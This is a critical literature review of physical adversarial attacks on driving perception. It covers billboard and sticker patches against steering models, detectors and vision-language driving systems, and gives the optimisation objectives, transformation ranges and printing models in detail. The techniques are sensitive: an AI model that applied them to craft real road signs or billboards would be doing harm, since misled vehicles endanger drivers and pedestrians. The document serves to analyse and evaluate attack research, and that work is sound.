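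PhysGAN clearly outperforms PhysFGSM on Dave-2 and Rambo, but the gap is smaller on Cg23. In one Cg23 scene the two mean square errors were 71.1 and 61.2. PhysFGSM is also a weak baseline, since it takes a single step from a single frame.

Some of the baseline figures are wrong. For the unaltered signs, five of the seven entries for Dave-2 are identical to those for Cg23, which is very unlikely for two different models. Another problem is an entry with a mean square error of 3.84 and a largest error of 1.79 degrees, which is impossible because a mean square error cannot exceed the square of the largest error, here 3.20. The baselines are all small compared with PhysGAN's results, so these mistakes don't affect the ranking, but they are a reason to check the other figures.

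### On the road, and the figure of 19.17 degrees

For the physical test, Kong and colleagues filmed the approach to a roadside board on a straight road, starting 70 feet (21 metres) away and driving at 10 mph. They used the footage to train a Dave-2 model and then PhysGAN. After pasting PhysGAN's printed sign over the original, they filmed the same approach at 20 mph, which takes about 2.4 seconds, and ran the Dave-2 model on the recording.

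They list the steering error in each of the 20 frames for both signs. Averaging the absolute errors in groups of five frames shows how the effect builds up:

| Frames | Original Apple sign | PhysGAN Apple sign | Original McDonald's sign | PhysGAN McDonald's sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.4° | 2.5° | 0.8° | 1.1° |
| 6–10 | 1.1° | 3.9° | 0.5° | 1.5° |
| 11–15 | 0.6° | 9.9° | 0.8° | 4.6° |
| 16–20 | 0.5° | 12.6° | 0.7° | 12.0° |
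| All | 0.7° | 7.2° | 0.7° | 4.8° |

The paper states that PhysGAN misleads "the average steering angle by up to 19.17 degrees". That number is the error in the last frame of the McDonald's drive-by, the largest of the 40 errors measured with the new signs. The average errors over the drive-bys are 7.2 and 4.8 degrees. The equivalent figure for the digital tests, 21.85 degrees, is also the largest error in a single frame. The mean square error in that scene was 145.7, so the average error was at most about 12.1 degrees.

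The altered signs still had a real effect. The original signs never caused an error above 2.2 degrees, and each altered sign pushed the steering the same way in all 20 frames, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling out. But most of the altered McDonald's sign's effect came in the last six frames, which cover about 0.7 seconds if the frames are evenly spaced. In the first nine frames, it caused an average error of 0.8 degrees, compared with 0.6 for the original. Kong and colleagues attribute the increase to the sign taking up more of the picture.

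They also compared PhysGAN on the road with RP2, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, after replacing RP2's classification loss with one for steering. PhysGAN caused a mean square steering error of 73.9 on Dave-2, compared with 23.5 for RP2. The errors were 99.2 and 25.2 on Cg23, and 87.6 and 32.5 on Rambo. Squaring exaggerates the difference. In degrees, the root mean square errors were 8.6 and 4.8 on Dave-2, 10.0 and 5.0 on Cg23, and 9.4 and 5.7 on Rambo, so PhysGAN's were 1.6 to 2 times as large.

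The evidence behind the Dave-2 comparison is thin, apparently a single drive-by past one sign. The entry's mean square error of 73.94 and largest error of 13.63 degrees exactly match those from the 20 frames of the Apple drive-by. The McDonald's drive-by would have given a mean square error of 50.09, about a third lower.

### Steering by the computed error

In these recordings a person drove the car straight, so the sign did not affect the car's path. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) criticises attack research for measuring prediction errors on fixed views and leaving out closed-loop control, in which every steering command changes the camera's next view.

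Kong and colleagues approximated such a loop by hand. A person drove at 5 mph and steered according to the error computed for Dave-2, with each second of driving representing one frame. With the PhysGAN sign, the car strayed up to 1.5 metres from the correct path and reached the curb after 10 seconds. It strayed 1.09 metres with RP2, 0.47 with the original sign and 0.29 with random noise, and did not reach the curb in any of these cases.

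The test shows that steering errors of this size can take a slow car out of its lane if nothing corrects them. The test is too imprecise to rank the attacks, because the car drifted almost half a metre even with the original sign in place, more than the 0.41 metres separating PhysGAN from RP2. The driver also held each error for a second, whereas a steering model that runs many times a second could respond sooner to a changed view.

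### What the comparisons leave open

Kong and colleagues trained the steering model and the generator on the same approach to the same board where they tested the sign. A model trained on one straight stretch may be easier to mislead than one trained on many roads. Printed random noise barely affected their model, so it wasn't sensitive to just any change, but the road test does not show whether the sign would work anywhere else.

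The comparisons also do not isolate the discriminator's contribution. PhysGAN uses more frames than RP2 or PhysFGSM, and it has an encoder and a discriminator that they lack. Any of these could account for its lead. A more informative baseline would be an attack that optimises over every frame without a discriminator. Such a method already existed, and three of PhysGAN's four authors also co-wrote its published version, but they did not include it in their comparison.

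### DeepBillboard, an attack without a GAN

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) optimises the pixels of a billboard directly. It searches for the single pattern that causes the largest total steering error over all frames of the drive-by, using perspective mapping to place the pattern in each frame. The objective has no term for realism. Zhou and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because anyone can rent a billboard, few rules govern what it looks like, and a strange pattern could pass as an advertisement for an art museum.

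Each frame has its own ideal pattern for misleading the model, and these patterns conflict where they require different colours in the same place. DeepBillboard reduces the conflict by using each frame to change only the pixels that most affect the model's steering in that frame. It usually keeps a combined change only if the total steering error over all frames rises, but it occasionally keeps others so that the search doesn't get stuck.

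An experiment on one 80-frame clip shows the effect of these conflicts. Optimising on the first 40 frames, where the billboard is small, gave a lower average error than optimising on the last 40. Letting each frame change more pixels usually helped, but it made the result worse in the early frames. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to interference between the changes for many frames within a small number of pixels.

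Like PhysGAN's, their road test used a six-by-four-foot board, a straight road and a speed of 20 mph. They filmed from 100 feet away and included training videos in which the car drove slightly to the left or right of the centre. One pattern was meant to turn the car left and another to turn it right. The table compares the average error they expected from the training videos with the average error they measured when driving past the printed pattern.

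| Light | Direction | Expected | Measured | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

All six tests moved the steering in the intended direction. The measured error was between 32% and 77% of the expected error, and about half on average. This shortfall is a direct measurement of the digital-to-physical gap for a moving car, and it is larger than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they write that the measured error is in many cases only slightly smaller. Light alone does not explain the variation, because at dusk one direction gave the strongest result and the other gave one of the weakest.

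The 19.8-degree threshold comes from a formula for how far a car leaves its path before the next correction. A car moving at speed $v$ for $t$ seconds, with a steering error of $\alpha'-\alpha$, drifts sideways by

$$d = v\,t\,\sin(\alpha'-\alpha).$$

At 20 mph, with a third of a second between corrections, an error of 19.8 degrees makes the car drift one metre. By this standard, 268 of the 900 frames were dangerous. But the formula assumes that the car immediately travels in a straight line at the wrong angle. The Udacity data used in the digital tests record the steering-wheel angle, and an ordinary car's front wheels turn by only about a fifteenth of that. If the model's output in the road test was also a steering-wheel angle, the car would drift a few centimetres in a third of a second, and only errors that persist over many frames would be dangerous.

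Some training choices may also make a model harder to mislead. Of the four models Zhou and colleagues attacked in the digital tests, the most resistant in most respects was a Dave variant whose developers had cropped the training images to the road surface. Its average error was as low as 0.44 degrees in one scene but reached 25 in another. Zhou and colleagues partly credit dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout normally operates only during training, so any benefit would come from teaching the model to rely less on a few features. Their tests do not separate this effect from that of the cropping.

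DeepBillboard's figure of 26.44 degrees is an average over a drive-by, unlike PhysGAN's 19.17. Its six measured averages have a mean of 12.6 degrees, compared with 7.2 and 4.8 for PhysGAN's two signs. These results show that an attack can produce large steering errors over many frames without a GAN, but they do not prove that direct optimisation is stronger, because the models, distances and boards differ. The discriminator may make a sign look more like a particular advertisement, though this probably weakens the attack, as it did for the patches that had to look natural.

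### Attacks without access to the weights

PhysGAN and DeepBillboard both need the target model's weights. To test FragGAN without them, Kong and colleagues trained a copy of Dave-2 to imitate the original's outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. In one digital scene, this roughly halved the average steering error the attack caused, from 12.5 to 6.1 degrees. But FragGAN made a separate image for every frame in those tests, so the result does not show how well a single sign would transfer.

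More recent work attacks driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in camera images and describe in words what the car should do. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) optimised a billboard pattern without using the model's gradients. They tried small random changes, compared the model's answers and adjusted the pattern towards the changes that worked, using about 6,000 queries per pattern. In a simulated highway scene, three models recommended turning right, towards a concrete barrier, in 75.6–81.7% of frames, against a baseline rate of 3.8–6.3% for inappropriate recommendations. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who does not know which model a car uses and can alter only existing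 billboards and bus shelters.

Other current planners score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores are often close, so a small change in the image can replace a safe path with an unsafe one. The researchers optimise a single patch across many scenes instead of one drive-by, also without a GAN. They again assume full access to the model, and they paste the patch into images digitally. Wong and colleagues found in simulation that a misled model does not always misdirect the car, because some driving software has control rules that can overrule the model.

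## What do random changes of angle, size and light add?

PhysGAN and DeepBillboard fit a sign to frames recorded during one drive toward it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead uses random, computer-generated changes to the image, so an attacker can prepare for views that nobody has filmed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and patch attacks have usually included some version of it since.

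### The objective and its gradient

Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the class the attacker wants. A standard targeted attack raises the probability $P(y^*\mid x')$ for a single image. EOT starts from a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations or changes of brightness, and looks for the one $x'$ that does best on average:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

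The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the visible difference $d$ between the altered and original images. It compares them after the transformation because the model receives the transformed image. An attacker who accepts a conspicuous patch can drop this term and limit the patch's area instead.

There are too many possible transformations to average over all of them. Each step of the search therefore draws $N$ at random and replaces the expected value of the first term with

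$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(y^*\mid t_i(x')\big).$$

The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of $N$, so 16 samples give half the error of 4. A small $N$ can still work because each step draws new transformations, so the errors partly cancel over many steps.

To improve the design, the attack has to trace the model's output back through each transformation to the design's own pixels. Many transformations have the form $t(x)=Ax+b$, where the matrix $A$ sets how much each design pixel contributes to each camera pixel, and $b$ adds whatever does not depend on the design. With $z=t(x')$, the chain rule gives

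$$\nabla_{x'} \log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big) = A^{\top}\,\nabla_{z}\log P(y^*\mid z).$$

The transpose $A^{\top}$ sends the gradient back in the same proportions. If the sign is far enough away that one camera pixel averages four design pixels, each of the four receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient. This view therefore pushes all four equally and cannot create contrast between them, so distant views favour coarse patterns. The attack averages the $N$ gradients and updates the design once.

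Athalye and colleagues also used EOT on solid objects, for which a 3D renderer supplies a new $A$ and $b$ for every pose.

### An example with three views

Suppose a camera is equally likely to photograph a sign from any of three positions. The table gives the probability that each of three patterns succeeds from each position.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
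| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Optimising an attack only for the first view would favour A or C over B. A plain average over the views puts B far ahead of A, but it also puts C slightly ahead of B, even though C usually fails in the third view.

The logarithm in Athalye and colleagues' objective changes this ranking. If the numbers are the probabilities that the model gives the target class, averaging their logarithms ranks the patterns by geometric mean. This puts B first, because a very low probability in any view sharply lowers the average. Other losses protect less against failure in a single view. TSEP-Attack, the edge-patch method of Ji and colleagues, averages the model's raw score for the correct class, which has no lower limit, so a huge drop in one view can make up for failure in another.

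### Geometric and photometric changes

Geometric changes move the design's pixels around in the image. Photometric changes alter their values. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine the two in TriPatch, an attack on pedestrian detectors that they describe in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \text{clip}\big(\alpha\cdot \text{transform}(x) + \eta,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

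Here "transform" rotates, scales and distorts the image, $\alpha$ is a random brightness factor, $\eta$ is random noise, and "clip" keeps the pixel values between black and white. Each kind of change stands for something that happens on a road:

| Change | Family | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Geometric | Distance to the sign |
| Rotation | Geometric | A tilted sign or camera |
| Perspective or shear | Geometric | A view from the side or from below |
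| Cropping and shifting | Geometric | An imprecise box around the sign |
| Brightness and contrast | Photometric | Sun, shade and camera exposure |
| Colour shift | Photometric | Printing error and coloured light |
| Blur | Photometric | Motion, poor focus and lost detail |
| Noise | Photometric | Random error in the sensor |

The important choice for geometric changes is their range. A sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so it quadruples as a car approaches from 40 metres to 10. *Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an attack that resizes its patch to between 25% and 125% of the original size, which covers a fivefold change in distance. TSEP-Attack's range of 90% to 110% covers only about a 1.2-fold change. Ji and colleagues need less variation in size because they crop each photograph to the sign, but cropping does not restore the detail lost with distance,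 and the changes they list do not include blur.

A change in brightness multiplies the gradient by a constant. If the change pushes a pixel beyond pure white or black, clipping sets the gradient at that pixel to zero, so that view no longer affects it. Adding noise does not alter the path of the gradient, but it penalises patterns that depend on exact pixel values. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it favours coarse patterns, much as distance does.

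Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. Under new random changes from the same distribution, the classifier output the target class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. Colours varied between prints, so they added random colour errors to the transformations, along with brightness factors from 0.5 to 2. In 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. The method can therefore work on real objects with only a rough model of printing and light, although two objects are a small sample.

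### RP2 and the printing penalties

Eykholt and colleagues argue that synthetic changes can miss physical effects. Their sticker attack, RP2 (short for Robust Physical Perturbations), therefore mixes real photographs of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, with synthetic cropping, brightness changes and spatial distortions. It minimises

$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\Big(f\big(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)\big),\,y^*\Big).$$

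$X^V$ is the mixed collection of images, and $J$ is the loss for the attacker's target class. The mask $M$ confines the alteration $\delta$ to the sticker's shape, and $T_i$ rotates or distorts the sticker to match the sign in image $i$. Real photographs capture effects that nobody thought to model, but Athalye and colleagues note that taking and preparing many of them for each object can be expensive. Eykholt and colleagues did not test RP2 without the photographs, so their results do not show how much the photographs add.

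In drive-by tests that began about 250 feet (76 metres) from a stop sign, RP2's abstract-art stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames against one classifier and 87.5% against another.

NPS is the non-printability score. For a set $P$ of printable colours and the set $R(\delta)$ of colours in the design,

$$\text{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'| .$$

The product is zero if a colour exactly matches a printable one. Athalye and colleagues instead look for a design that still works when its colours print wrongly, which suits a printer whose errors vary from one print to the next.

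RP2 has no smoothness penalty, but many later attacks do. The usual one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV}=\sum_{r,c}\sqrt{h_{r,c}^2+v_{r,c}^2},$$

where $h_{r,c}$ and $v_{r,c}$ are the differences between the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ and its neighbours to the right and below. Minimising the sum removes fine speckle, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. According to Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, both penalties come from earlier work by Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames.

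A smoothness penalty alone would be lowest for a uniform patch, so it has to be balanced against the attack loss. TriPatch also penalises patches whose pixel values vary too little. Bagley and colleagues object that penalising total variation produces gradual colour transitions. They instead group pixels into regions of uniform colour with sharp edges, which degrade less as the camera moves away, and report a stronger attack in both digital and physical tests.

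### Which changes matter most?

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to measure what it contributes. Two recent papers on attacking detectors include ablations, but neither tests changes of angle and size separately from changes of light. Yan and colleagues vary TriPatch's attack losses, their weights, the patch size and the length of training, but always keep the random transformations.

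Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present the other attack, AdvAD, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They optimise one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and also test it on a third, SSD. Their ablation keeps rotation, cropping and colour changes in place. Its closest test of a transformation is removing "patch cutout", which blanks out a random square of the patch during training. Removing cutout weakened the attack slightly, raising the detectors' mean average precision by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

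Removing the smoothness penalty had a larger but less consistent effect. Faster R-CNN's score rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, YOLOv5's rose by 1.4 points, and SSD's fell by 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues say that smoothness helps in the physical world, but these scores come from image files.

The best evidence on the two families of changes comes from Yuan and Zhang, who trained patches with only one group of changes at a time. They optimised each patch from a single view of an everyday object and tested it in their 3D reconstructions. Geometric changes alone (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) worked almost as well across viewing angles as the full set. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution and colour depth, had success rates close to zero in most views. These non-geometric changes still seem useful in combination with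 the geometric ones, because the full set worked over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone.

The experiment does not establish how much changes of light and colour add. Yuan and Zhang did not train a version with only brightness, contrast and colour changes, and their test varied the camera's position but not the lighting. They found that the weight of the printability score hardly mattered, but they inserted the patches into the reconstructions digitally, so a penalty meant to prevent printing errors could not show much benefit. More smoothness helped a little at favourable distances.

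### Why a wider range is not always better

Training patches on a wider range of random changes helps up to a point. *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) reports that training on a wider range of camera distances made patches effective over a wider range of sizes. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, patches trained without EOT almost never worked away from the original view. Weak EOT, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped slightly, while strong EOT, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 70% to 125%, helped a lot. Widening the ranges further, to 30 degrees and 60–140%, brought no consistent gain. They changed all the ranges and the number of samples together, so the results do not show which change stopped helping.

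The gains eventually stop because different views require different changes to the same pixels, as the frames of a drive-by do in DeepBillboard. Fine detail works better up close, while large blocks of colour work better from far away. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger alteration, so capping the alteration's size makes the attack weaker in some views. In their extreme example, a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, which defeats any design. A complicated mixture of transformations can also make the search for a design harder. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which attacks traffic signs, limits its transformations to justified ranges for this reason.

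One way to reduce the conflict is to start the search with distant views and move gradually to near ones, as *Beyond the Patch* (2026) does. The distant views fix the coarse pattern, and the near ones add the detail.

EOT also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work under changes outside the chosen distribution. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch made for an object in one scene to an object of the same type in another scene, its success rate fell almost to the rate with no patch.

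### What the average hides

An attack with a good average success rate can still fail nearly always at some distances. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports a patch that succeeded 53% of the time at 2 to 4 metres. At 8 to 10 metres, neither that patch nor any other in the test had any effect.

Yuan and Zhang's photographs of printed patches show a less regular pattern. They attached patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 300 photographs of each. The average success rate was 45.3%, but it varied widely with distance and viewing angle:

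| Distance | Under 15° | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The rate is surprisingly high at 1 to 3 metres and more than 45 degrees. The mix of objects may differ between cells, so the table does not isolate the effect of angle.

An average can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. RP2's graffiti stickers succeeded from 10 of 15 positions, or 67%. All five failures were within 10 feet (3 metres) of the sign, and the stickers worked from every position between 15 and 40 feet. A moving car has to decide to stop before it gets that close, so failures at that range offer little protection. RP2's stickers for the other classifier succeeded from 12 of 15 positions, but their failures were scattered. They failed at an angle of 15 degrees from both 10 and 15 feet, but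 worked at the same angle from 20 feet.

### The cost of more samples

Each transformed image needs its own forward and backward pass through the target model, so the cost of a step grows linearly with $N$. If $C_f$ is the cost of those two passes and $C_0$ covers everything that happens once per step, the total for $K$ steps is roughly

$$K\,(C_0 + N\,C_f).$$

Ji and colleagues use $N=4$ samples as a compromise between robustness and computation. Going from 4 samples to 16 quadruples the model's computation but only halves the random error in the estimate. Yuan and Zhang use 8 samples in their standard setting. Athalye and colleagues use 40 for 3D objects. Rendering each new pose adds computation, so at each step they draw at least 8 new poses and reuse the rest from the previous step.

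## Can a learned model of printing, cameras and streets close the remaining gap?

With EOT, the attacker guesses which random changes will imitate the effects of a printer, a camera and a street. The attacker can instead learn those changes from data, for example by photographing printouts and training a network to imitate the photographs. Researchers often call this domain adaptation, where a domain is a kind of image, such as digital files or photographs of printouts. The name covers three different techniques.

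Image translation trains a network to turn an image from one domain into its counterpart in another, such as a digital image into a photograph of its printout.

Feature alignment changes the model. A detector often does worse on a new domain because its inner layers respond differently to the new images. In the version that *Adapting Vehicle Detector to Target Domain by Adversarial Prediction Alignment* (2021) uses, a discriminator $D$ receives the features $M(x)$ that the detector computes and estimates the probability that they come from the old domain. With $x_s$ for old images and $x_t$ for new ones, the two losses are

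$$\min_{D}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(M(x_s))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(M(x_t))\big)\big], \qquad \min_{M}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(M(x_t))\big].$$

The second loss trains the detector to produce features for new images that the discriminator scores as old. This helps the detector's developers, but attackers have little direct use for it because they cannot change the target model's weights, and none of the attacks below relies on it. Some methods, such as CyCADA, described in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combine alignment with translation. In *PhysPatch* (2025), "alignment" instead means matching an attacked image's features to those of a chosen picture, so that the attack transfers between models.

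With the remaining technique, the attacker optimises the attack inside a driving simulator or a 3D scene rebuilt from recordings of a real street.

### D2P: translate first, then attack

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, used image translation to make printed attacks more robust. They printed 200 photographs on an inkjet printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and trained a translator $p$ as in an ordinary GAN, with the photographed printouts as the real images.

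The two designs tested were Pix2pix and CycleGAN. Pix2pix also penalises the pixel-by-pixel difference between a translated file and the photograph of its own printout, so it needs closely aligned pairs of files and photographs. CycleGAN doesn't need pairs. It trains a second generator to translate back, and penalises any difference between the result and the original file.

Their attack, D2P, first translates the clean image $x$ and then uses EOT to find an alteration for the translated version:

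$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L\Big(f\big(t(p(x)+\delta)\big),\,y^*\Big) + c\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. The printout shows $p(x)+\delta$.

In this formula, D2P applies $p$ only to the clean image and adds the alteration afterwards, so $p$ never processes the alteration, which is the part that has to survive printing. A full model of printing would apply $p$ to the altered image, as $p(x+\delta)$, and the attack could then account for how the printer changes the alteration.

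Jan and colleagues justify this design by arguing that an image loses most of its detail the first time someone prints and photographs it, so an image that has already been through a simulated round should lose less in the real one. They put 30 images through four real rounds and compared each result with the original file. Structural similarity fell from 1 to 0.69 after one round, then to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, which fits the argument. The mean square error fits it less well, because it rose by 1,789 in the first round, 1,392 in the second and 1,445 in the third, and levelled off only in the fourth.

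In the main test, they attacked 102 other photographs, each time targeting the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. Every attack method they compared succeeded on every image in digital form. The table gives the share of images on which each attack still succeeded after they printed the images and photographed them from straight ahead.

| Attack | Chosen wrong label ranked first | Correct label ranked first |
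|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| RP2 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| EOT | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| D2P with CycleGAN | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| D2P with pix2pix | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| D2P from real photographs | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The basic iterative method does not account for printing, and more than doubling its permitted alteration raised its success rate to only 0.01. Most of the improvement over this method comes from EOT, and translation adds at most another 13 points.

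### Does the translator work by imitating the printer?

The last row of the table tests whether D2P gained its lead by imitating the printer and camera faithfully. Jan and colleagues replaced the translated image with a real photograph of the printout, which is what a perfect translator would produce. If faithful imitation explained the lead, the real photographs should have done at least as well as pix2pix, but they did slightly worse.

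The comparison between the two translators supports the same conclusion. CycleGAN's output was closer to the real photographs than pix2pix's, with a perceptual difference of 0.28 against 0.38, but its attack was weaker. Jan and colleagues suggest that pix2pix loses some of the original image's features, which leaves less evidence for the correct label and makes the image easier to attack.

Their other measurements strengthen that suspicion. The structural similarity between pix2pix's output and the real photographs was 0.45, whereas an untranslated file scored 0.69 against its own photograph. The two tests used different images, but if the scores are comparable, translation made the files less like the photographs they were supposed to imitate.

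D2P also had more room to change the picture. All the attacks had the same limit on how much they could alter an image, but D2P measured the alteration from the translated image and the others measured it from the original, so the translator's own changes did not count towards D2P's limit. Starting EOT from a slightly faded or blurred copy of each image would have helped to separate the effect of lost detail from that of faithful modelling, but Jan and colleagues do not report such a test.

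The sample is too small to support a firmer conclusion. Pix2pix and the real photographs differ by about seven images, and the real photographs and plain EOT differ by about six, so chance could explain either difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for D2P's 13-point lead over EOT, but the cause of that lead is still unknown.

D2P kept its lead over EOT when conditions changed. With the printout turned by 45 degrees, D2P succeeded 62% of the time and EOT 33%, even though the translator had been trained only on frontal views. With a different phone, D2P scored 0.90 and EOT 0.68. The phone result is reassuring because an attack fitted to one device can fail on others. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* describes attacks that fool one camera's processing but don't affect other cameras with the same classifier.

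Switching from an inkjet to a laser printer improved EOT as much as the translator had. EOT's score rose from 0.78 to 0.91, matching D2P's score on the inkjet, while D2P's rose to 0.97. Changing the classifier had a much larger effect, lowering D2P to between 0.35 and 0.54 and EOT to between 0.17 and 0.45.

The D2P experiments took place indoors, in normal room light, with sheets of paper on a turntable and a printed code that let software find and crop each picture. The alteration covered the whole image, so there was no street around it. The results cover the effects of a printer and a camera, but not most of what makes a moving car hard to attack.

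### Measuring the colours directly

A neural network may be more than the colour problem needs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, photographed 44 pairs of real traffic signs, with and without a printed patch, in four scenes with different lighting. They then tried to predict the patch's colours in the photograph from the clean sign alone. Their simplest model applies the same two numbers to every pixel of the patch $P$:

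$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta .$$

The contrast $\alpha$ and the brightness $\beta$ come from comparing the photographed sign with a standard picture of that sign. The typical error was 0.110, against 0.117 for the best version of a method that matches average colours and 0.113 for a fitted polynomial, whose extra flexibility did not reduce the error.

Lighting has a large effect on the results. When Hingun and colleagues pasted patches into street photographs without correcting for lighting, the measured success rate rose by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another. A translator trained on printouts under one indoor lamp would miss this part of the gap. Random colour changes during optimisation, the EOT remedy, did not help the attacker much. One detector missed 15.4% of the signs without them and at most 16.1% with them.

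Other researchers calibrate the printer. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, trains a small network on a colour chart and a photograph of its printout, then applies the learned correction during optimisation. Unlike D2P's translator, this correction acts on the patch itself. Shrestha and colleagues restricted their decals to their own printer's measured colours and tested why this helped against some models. Neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the benefit. Palettes matched on both, and differing only in hue, gave net success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. A generic list of printable colours may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the actual printer.

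Good equipment does not close the gap between digital and printed patches. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used a professional printer costing about $35,000. Digital patches lowered two detectors' average confidence in five objects from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches, when printed, lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect.

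They also report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure makes the difference look larger than it is, because it counts any change, however small. In photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed too.

### Putting the camera in the loop

Biton and colleagues use a physical projector and camera instead of a simulation. The projector displays the current patch on the object, the camera photographs the scene, and the attack updates the patch from the photograph before repeating the cycle. The photographs capture the effects of colour errors, room light and sensor noise, so nobody has to model them.

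In the laboratory, under one patch attack, the detector's confidence in a stop sign was 1.00 when the patch was printed and 0 when it was learned through the projector. For a toy-sized car, the figures were 0.96 and 0.16.

However, the comparison changes both how the patches were learned and how they were displayed. The digitally learned patches were stickers, while the physically learned ones were projected light, which also brightened the surrounding scene. Projecting a digitally learned patch would have shown how much the learning method contributed, but this was not one of the three conditions compared.

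The learned patches also seem to fit one viewpoint closely. The camera had two lenses, and taking the higher of their two confidence scores raised the score for the car from 0.16 to 0.59. Across 81 runs on the car, the median drop in confidence was 45% from straight ahead but only 6% and 11% at 20 degrees to either side, although this difference was not statistically significant. The attack removed all of the detector's confidence in white, light grey and yellow cups, but less than half for orange and blue ones. Biton and colleagues demonstrated the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign, but it requires a stationary object and a projector with a clear line of sight, so it provides little evidence about a printed sign that a car approaches at speed.

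Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, keep the printer in the loop. The obstacle is that nobody can compute a gradient through a real printer and camera. Their solution is a straight-through gradient, which uses the real photograph to calculate the model's loss and then pretends, for the gradient only, that printing changed nothing. With $d$ for everything the printer and camera do, the model's input is

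$$(x+\delta) + \text{sg}\big[d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big],$$

where sg marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two copies of $x+\delta$ cancel, so the model receives exactly the photograph $d(x+\delta)$. The gradient passes through the first copy as if the printer were not there.

This works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph. The attacks Xu and colleagues used on paper need the direction of each change but not its size. The approximation fails if the photograph is even slightly misaligned with the file.

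Xu and colleagues tested straight-through gradients on six images, five of which the classifier got right when they were printed unaltered. When no pixel could change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier still got three of the six printed images right after an ordinary iterative attack, but none after an attack using straight-through gradients. The changes were too faint to notice, whereas most physical attacks need bold patterns. But six images are very few, and every step of the search needed a new printout and a new photograph. Xu and colleagues suggest adding EOT to cope with changing conditions, but had not yet done so.

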